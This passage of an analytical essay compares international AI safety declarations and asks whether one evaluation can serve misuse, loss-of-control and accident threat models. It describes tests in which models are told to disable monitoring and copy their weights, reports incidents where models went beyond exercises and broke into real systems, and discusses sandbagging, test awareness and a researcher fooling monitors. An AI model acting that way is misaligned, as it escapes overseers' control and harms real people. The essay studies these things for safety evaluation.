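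| Venice | States, philanthropists, companies and experts | "A significant fraction" of global spending on AI research | Independent research on safety and verification |

Some of the signatories had wanted more than a third. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*. For a company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research, equal spending on safety and on everything else would mean $4.5 billion for safety, and a third would mean $3 billion. "A significant fraction" could mean $3 billion or $450 million, so people who favoured either amount could have signed in Venice.

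The share is also hard to check because it depends on what counts as safety. Suppose the same company spends $0.5 billion studying dangerous abilities and hidden goals, $1 billion on filters against illegal content and $1.5 billion on making its models more reliable. Its share is exactly one third if all three count as safety, but only 5.6% if just the first does. The *Science* paper's list of research challenges includes robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in new situations, which customers would pay for anyway. A company could therefore meet the target partly by relabelling product development.

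Cost may explain why governments and companies left the figure out of their declarations. It explains the change between Beijing and Venice less well, since the scientists were not going to pay. Of the 31 people on one list of Venice signatories, 16 had already endorsed a third at Oxford or in Beijing. They may have thought the figure unrealistic by then. Or they may have been writing about something else, because the Venice sentence describes new international funds rather than the budgets of individual companies, and it doesn't withdraw the earlier demand.

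Some of the Beijing signatories worked for companies that would have had to pay. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed. Their signatures are better evidence of real agreement than a professor's, though neither man bound his company. Two months later Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments, which don't specify a share of spending for safety.

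### What the declarations kept

None of the four declarations that governments and companies made at Bletchley, in Seoul and in 2026 repeats the scientists' call for developers to register models above a threshold. New York requires an ownership statement, which identifies the large developers to the state but not the models they are training.

The requirement for proof of safety survived in an altered form. The Seoul companies' promise to hold back models with intolerable risks resembles the Beijing demand in structure. But each company judges its own evidence, whereas the Oxford signatories wanted developers to satisfy a regulator.

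The shutdown measure also changed. At Oxford, the scientists wanted governments to terminate any system that crossed a red line, "including all copies". The developers' shutdown promise in the Paris Declaration doesn't cover copies that other people have downloaded.

Proposals for outside checks have kept more of their detail. The Venice statement asks for auditors to have "sufficient access" to staff, systems and records. The Call for Control also uses the phrase "sufficient access" but doesn't list what it covers. The phrase is too common to prove that one document copied the other.

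The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026), which covers both AI and nuclear weapons, contains a measure similar to the first Beijing red line. It opposes fully automated self-improvement by AI "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". The Beijing red line required a human to approve and assist with the improvement, while the Rome wording would let the process run without any human involvement, provided that somebody could watch and stop it.

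The organisers said Chinese officials received the Beijing proposals warmly, but official texts have mostly used broader terms. In July 2024 the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) stressed "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". Two years later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", in a speech quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI.

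Xi's phrase may be broader than the scientists' main concern, although the two sound alike. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, points to an essay published a day before the speech in the Communist Party's leading theory journal. The essay's idea of human control includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. American safety researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean the ability to correct or stop a system. People with either view could sign a statement in favour of human control and then fund quite different work.

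### Agreeing on what to research

More than 100people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a much larger and more varied group than for any IDAIS statement. They included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, along with officials from several governments, and all took part as individuals. The draft combined research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other agendas. It went to the 14 steering committee members and everyone who attended the May meeting, and the writers revised it through several rounds of comments. Bengio and colleagues mention no vote, so a contributor may have strongly supported a given priority or merely not objected to it.

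The priorities are quite detailed. On biological weapons, they include:

- uplift studies, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
- shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data
- methods for removing dangerous knowledge from openly released models, with tests of whether someone can train it back in
- worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

These items specify what to study and often how, but not who should do the work, who should fund it, when it should be finished or what should follow from the results. A biologist could tell whether a research project fits the agenda, but the contributors made no promises, so nobody could check whether one had been broken.

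Agreement on research is easy to reach, partly because a research agenda can grow to include everyone's favourite topic, whereas each new requirement takes somebody's money or time. Research can also postpone a dispute. Suppose one expert would ban a model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 10 percentage points, and another would allow anything up to 40. Both can support better uplift studies, since both want to know where current models stand and each may expect the results to help their case, but a rule would force them to choose a number. Dong similarly writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can work out which abilities to test and what evidence a developer should supply, but that verification can't take all the politics out of decisions such as where to place red lines.

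Seven of the 14 steering committee members, and one of the lead writers, also co-wrote the *Science* paper, which proposed much stronger measures. Bengio and colleagues argued there that regulators should give outside auditors access to a model's inner workings from the start of development, and that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if necessary. The Singapore agenda contains no such demands because the organisers had ruled research on AI policy out of scope. That choice probably made it easier to bring in more than a hundred people, though it also suited a meeting about technical research. It also means that the agenda can't be used to tell how many of the other participants would have supported licensing.

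The agenda acknowledges that research is not enough. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will adopt the best practices. On this view, the obstacle is often a lack of requirements, and the Singapore text does not try to reach agreement on requirements.

### How many independent witnesses?

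IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. The lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people, 28 of whom signed at least twice. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, who lead organisations that have run the meetings. The organisers' other page also counts Zhang Ya-Qin as a Venice signatory, which would bring the number who signed all four to seven.

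The share of signatories who had signed an earlier document in the series rose from 11 of 24 in Beijing to 16 of 31 in Venice and 21 of 32 in Shanghai. Some rise was likely as the pool of past signatories grew. Still, about two-thirds of the Shanghai signatories were endorsing work from a series they had already joined.

The leadership of the Singapore Consensus overlaps heavily with this group. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee had signed at least one of the four IDAIS statements, and a ninth, Tegan Maharaj, co-wrote the *Science* paper. Zhou Bowen did neither, but he directs the laboratory that helped to host IDAIS in Shanghai. Of the roughly 90 other contributors to the 2026 text, only nine appear on the IDAIS lists. Most of those who commented on the draft were therefore new to the series, but people from a small circle had largely decided what it contained.

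The documents also openly build on one another. The Venice statement refers to the Beijing red lines by name. Both Singapore texts draw on the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley requested (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for an international agreement, calls for limits that "build upon and enforce" existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

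Bengio's name appears on many of the texts. He co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, a ten-point text on scientific cooperation and responsible AI, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. He and Hinton also signed an open letter urging slower development of superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*.

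A standard formula for correlated opinions can estimate how much this overlap weakens the evidence. If *n* texts have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The seven scientists' texts here are the *Science* paper, the first four IDAIS statements and the two editions of the Singapore Consensus. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 7 / 2.8 = 2.5 independent texts, and with 0.6, to 7 / 4.6, or about 1.5. Nobody has measured the true correlation, and it can't be calculated by counting shared names. But even a correlation of 0.3 would remove most of the apparent weight of seven endorsements.

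The evidence that the one-third share was copied is close to conclusive. The exact figure appeared in the paper and, within a week, in the Oxford statement, and six people put their names to both. A vague call for "more investment in safety" could have arisen independently in each text, so copying would have been much harder to detect.

Copying explains where a proposal came from better than it explains who accepted it. Zhang Peng and Li Hang did not invent the one-third share, but each could have declined to sign. Thirteen of the 24 Beijing signatories were not on the Oxford list. Their signatures are some evidence that people outside the original group found the demands acceptable, but not that anyone else would have come up with the same ones.

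### Did the signatories already agree?

A sceptic can object that the IDAIS signatories were self-selected. The Oxford statement warns of an "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and the Beijing statement begins with a similar warning. Someone who thinks this fear is science fiction would probably not attend and would certainly not sign. The Chinese participants may be especially unrepresentative. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists shared Western worries about extreme risks. A year later it credited the creation of China's AI safety association partly to a group of "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophe.

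An individual's signature may also reveal little about their institution's views. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the Chinese think tank CAICT, signed the Shanghai statement on deception and loss of control in July 2025. That November, a CAICT report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

Self-selection does little to support the view that safety measures recur only because they are vague. People who share a fear can still disagree about who should carry the burden of proof, particularly when some of them run AI companies and others advise rival governments. The IDAIS signatories stated plainly who should carry it, and they named a budget share that would be a heavy expense for an AI company.

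The objection weakens the robustness explanation much more. The Beijing red lines cover both misuse and loss of control, but the same people feared both. To show that a measure appeals to people whichever danger they fear, a statement would need signatories who fear only one of the two. The later meetings provide slightly better evidence, because evaluations stayed on the list each time while the emphasis moved from deception in Shanghai to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse in London in 2026. However, Tsinghua University's summary of the London statement mentions evaluations only as "robust evaluation capacities", which could mean a different set of tests for each danger.

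The Singapore contributors had more varied fears than the IDAIS group, but they agreed only on research, while the IDAIS group agreed on duties. None of these texts has both a group of contributors as varied as Singapore's and demands as burdensome as Beijing's.

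## Whether one specified evaluation serves several threat models

To test whether a demanding measure helps against whichever danger one has in mind, we can specify the measure and check it against each danger. This is more direct than relying on the scientists' signatures, which can't show that it does. Evaluation is the natural candidate because all eight consensus documents include it.

### The argument in three premises

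The robustness explanation of why evaluations recur depends on three premises:

1. Signatories hold different threat models.
2. Each signatory finds evaluation useful under their own threat model.
3. It is the same evaluation in each case.

Signatories hold different threat models, at least in the larger groups. They probably also find evaluation useful, because people want to know more about almost any danger. We can't be sure of this from their signatures, since some may have signed because evaluation requires little of them. Vague wording casts doubt on the claim that they all have the same evaluation in mind, but not on either of these premises. That claim already looked doubtful because American and Chinese documents described such different tests for dangerous chemicals.

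The recurrence of the word "evaluation" is evidence that each danger has some test that helps, but the robustness explanation holds only if one test helps with every danger, or something close to that. In the same way, if one patient needs insulin, another an antibiotic and a third a blood thinner, all three can truthfully say that medicine would help them, but no single drug would help them all.

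### Three tests under one name

Here are three evaluations, specified closely enough to compare.

- **Novice uplift study.** Researchers compare how well randomly assigned groups of novices do, with and without the model, at harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon.
- **Autonomy test.** Testers put the model in a copy of a company's network and instruct it to switch off the monitoring software and copy its own weights to an outside machine. They count how often it succeeds.
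- **Propensity test.** Testers put the model in the same network and give it an ordinary job, such as fixing a slow program. The monitoring software is within its reach, but nobody asks it to touch that. They count how often it does so anyway.

The autonomy test measures what a model can do against its operators' wishes, and the propensity test measures what it tends to do.

The three dangers to check these tests against are misuse, loss of control, and accidents from hasty deployment. As an example of the third, suppose a company racing a rival sells hospitals a drug-ordering agent before anyone has measured how often it gets the dose wrong. Patients die, although nobody intended harm and the agent has no hidden goals.

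| | Misuse by terrorists | Loss of control | Accident from hasty deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice uplift study** | A lot, for one kind of weapon | Almost nothing | Which safeguards must be ready before release |
| **Autonomy test** | Something about hacking, nothing about pathogens | A lot if the model fails, less if it succeeds | How strong the containment must be |
| **Propensity test** | Almost nothing | A lot, if the model doesn't recognise the test | How often the model oversteps, but not how often it errs |

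The uplift study directly measures one form of misuse, and companies have acted on such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that "concerning results in bio uplift trials" were a reason for his company's strong biological safeguards, in a reply to a critic reproduced in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, a study of how much a model helps novices with biology doesn't show how much it would help an expert team or a hacker.

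The same study shows almost nothing about loss of control, because humans plan the work and want the model's help. At most, it suggests that a model with dangerous knowledge would do more damage if it escaped. For a company tempted to release too early, the study shows which safeguards have to be ready but not whether they are switched on. No uplift study would have found the gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the article, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. The company still changed its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery made other unknown gaps seem more likely.

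A model that disables monitoring software on instruction in the autonomy test could do the same for a criminal, unless it refused. The skills tested overlap with those needed for a cyberattack but have little to do with pathogens. For loss of control, if the model fails after testers have worked hard to bring out its best performance, its goals hardly matter for now. If it succeeds, one obstacle to loss of control is gone, but testers still don't know whether the model would ever try. The test also shows how well a company would have to contain a faulty model. It does not measure ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong drug, which an agent might make even if it could never escape from a hospital's network.

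The propensity test is nearly useless against terrorists because they would be the model's operators. A model that never acts against its operators' wishes would pass the test and then help the terrorists. Checking whether it refuses dangerous requests requires a separate test. The propensity test directly addresses loss of control, provided the model doesn't recognise the test. It also helps assess the risk of accidents, since a model with no goals of its own may still do something reckless to finish a job. But it misses honest errors, such as misreading a dose.

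None of these tests would satisfy someone whose main concern is mass unemployment. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put labour market effects in the last group. They count both loss of control and unreliability as malfunctions, though the two need quite different tests.

### A test that revealed more than its designers intended

The categories in the table can overlap. In a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse and deliberately left its internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the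 model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

AISI set out to measure the model's ability, but the transcripts also contained evidence about what the model tends to do and what accidents it could cause if deployed carelessly. The test was therefore useful to people with three different concerns, which is the best support in these cases for the claim that a single test can serve several threat models.

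But the exercise was a poor substitute for a propensity test. It instructed the model to break into a network, so the 21% can't be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave while fixing a slow program. People can also draw different lessons from the same transcripts. Anthropic had a separate set of incidents in which a misconfigured test gave its models access to real systems. According to the advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, the company wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained these incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both sets of incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

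### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common, and so had exploiting loopholes in evaluations. They concluded that testers could miss dangerous capabilities before a release.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects the three tests differently. The instructions in an autonomy test are so odd that the model may well guess it is a test, but this affects the result only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Similarly, an uplift study is affected only if the model gives the volunteers worse advice than it could. A propensity test is more fragile because it measures how a model behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences.

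Suppose a model would misuse its access on 10% of real occasions, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 20% × 10% = 2% of runs. In 50 runs, they would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if the model never recognised a test. More runs would bring the measured rate closer to 2%, not to the true rate of 10%.

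Researchers can exclude runs in which the model's written reasoning shows signs that it is aware of being evaluated. In work published on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic similarly chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being in an evaluation. The researchers said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness, because a model can notice an evaluation without writing that down. They also noted that a simulated deployment never exactly reproduces a real one.

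Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were in fact online and broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A model that believes nothing is real may attack systems it would otherwise leave alone. Testers therefore have to ask how far bad behaviour in a simulation, like good behaviour, would carry over to real settings.

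The same set-up can rarely measure both ability and propensity well. Testers measuring ability can be open about the exercise and may get better results by coaching the model, but those measuring propensity have to make the situation look real without letting it hurt anybody.

### Unable or unwilling

Two people can have very different reasons for agreeing that a model poses little risk. One thinks it is unable to cause a catastrophe, while the other thinks it wouldn't cause one even if it could.

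Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses both reasons in its argument about misalignment. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a model used only internally. One claim, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the skill to evade the oversight that would otherwise expose them. Three others are about alignment, such as the claim that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Two more are that the company would probably, or somewhat probably, prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

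Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed opinion about the company's evidence, not a new test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

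An invented example shows why the reason matters. Two companies each estimate the chance that their model will cause a disaster by multiplying the chance that it tries by the chance that an attempt would succeed.

| | Chance that it tries | Chance that it succeeds | Risk now | Risk if success rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Company Y | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

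Both companies can truthfully report a risk of one in a thousand. But Company X's model is safe only because it is incompetent, and the next version could be 250 times as dangerous. METR's judgement about Anthropic is closer to Company X's position, although nobody has figures like these for real models. Company Y's risk could also rise, since a new model may have different tendencies as well as greater skill. Anthropic lists a sudden change in tendencies or skill among the limitations of its argument.

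The two kinds of evidence are also less separate than the multiplication implies. Testers can trust a clean propensity test only if the model isn't good enough to fake one. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 states this condition as a separate claim, "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment", and supports it partly with the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The previous year's pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) similarly supported the claim that Claude Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals partly with the model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations. As models become more capable, testers therefore lose the argument from inability and some of their confidence in the alignment results at the same time.

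It is already getting harder to show that a model is unable to do something. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) described another exercise, in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, played the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. This conclusion would be weaker if a model could plan the attack without writing anything down.

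Experience is a third source of confidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, it agreed that the risk was very low, although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. Some of its confidence came from the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but a company can't have it before a release, which is when most of the consensus documents call for evaluations.

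The robustness explanation was probably more accurate for the models of 2023 than it is now, because those models were weaker and a weak model is reassuring under almost any threat model. If a model can't follow a long plan or answer graduate-level questions, it is little use to terrorists and unlikely to escape. A general test of ability could then serve everyone except those worried about accidents, since weak models make plenty of mistakes. A capable but well-aligned model reassures people who fear loss of control, but not those who fear terrorists.

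### What the tests share

People who want different AI tests may all need the same buildings, staff, contracts and legal powers, just as a hospital needs only one laboratory to test for diabetes and anaemia. This is a better argument for the robustness explanation than the claim that one test detects everything.

Suppose a secure testing centre costs $30 million a year, and each of three test programmes costs a further $10 million. Three groups with different fears, each running one programme, would pay $40 million each if they worked alone, but $20 million each if they split the cost of the centre equally. Each group has a reason to support the centre even if it thinks the other two groups' fears are unfounded.

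Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identified three difficulties that countries would face in evaluating one another's models. The evaluators must have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the test must be effective. Solving the first two would help with any test. One of their suggestions is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. It could show that the model under test is the one the company deploys. They doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. They also thought that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even with perfect security, because the science of evaluation is young.

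The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for secure facilities. The same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents that Anthropic described. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. After finding it, the company scanned roughly 481 million. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, and in May they probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Security therefore matters to anyone who gives an evaluator an unreleased model or a list of dangerous questions, whichever catastrophe they are worried about. Uplift studies also need things that a sealed computer network can't provide, such as a laboratory and human volunteers.

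Rules on access and publication also help with every test. For a check of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, including its visible reasoning, along with the company's answers to a questionnaire and its scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Such a right protects readers whether the redacted material concerns pathogens or escape attempts.

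Evaluations differ in the length and kind of access they need. Ten days might be enough to run a set of automated tasks, but a laboratory trial with volunteers could take months. An uplift study needs a version of the model without safeguards, while a propensity test needs a convincing imitation of the real deployment. Skilled staff are also only partly interchangeable. Anyone running these tests should understand statistics and know how to get the best out of a model, but few people can both supervise a biology trial and recognise a model that is faking good behaviour.

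A duty to act on results is the most valuable of the shared parts, because none of the tests achieves much without one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why the duty needs careful wording. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, yet thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the danger is still small. With findings like these, a company could wait if the duty applied only when a model "has crossed" the threshold, but would have to act if the duty applied whenever it couldn't rule this out. Legislators can choose between these wordings once for all the tests, and can also settle who decides, how quickly, and whether the company has to publish its response.

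They can't settle the response in the same way, because it depends on the threat. A bad uplift result calls for filters on biological questions, and perhaps for restricting access to the weights. Those filters wouldn't stop a model from tampering with its monitors. Its developers would have to retrain the model or keep it away from important systems. A drug-ordering agent with a high error rate might only need a pharmacist to approve each order.

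The shared parts are therefore secure facilities, proof that the evaluators have the right model, rules on what they may publish, and a procedure for acting on results. Signatories worried about different threats could agree on exact wording for all of these and mean the same thing by it, so the third premise holds for this part of the measure. It fails for the tests themselves, because the three tests measure different things, need different conditions and lead to different remedies, and a model can pass any one of them while failing the others. If a declaration promises "evaluations" without listing them, readers can't tell which threats the signatories intend to test for.
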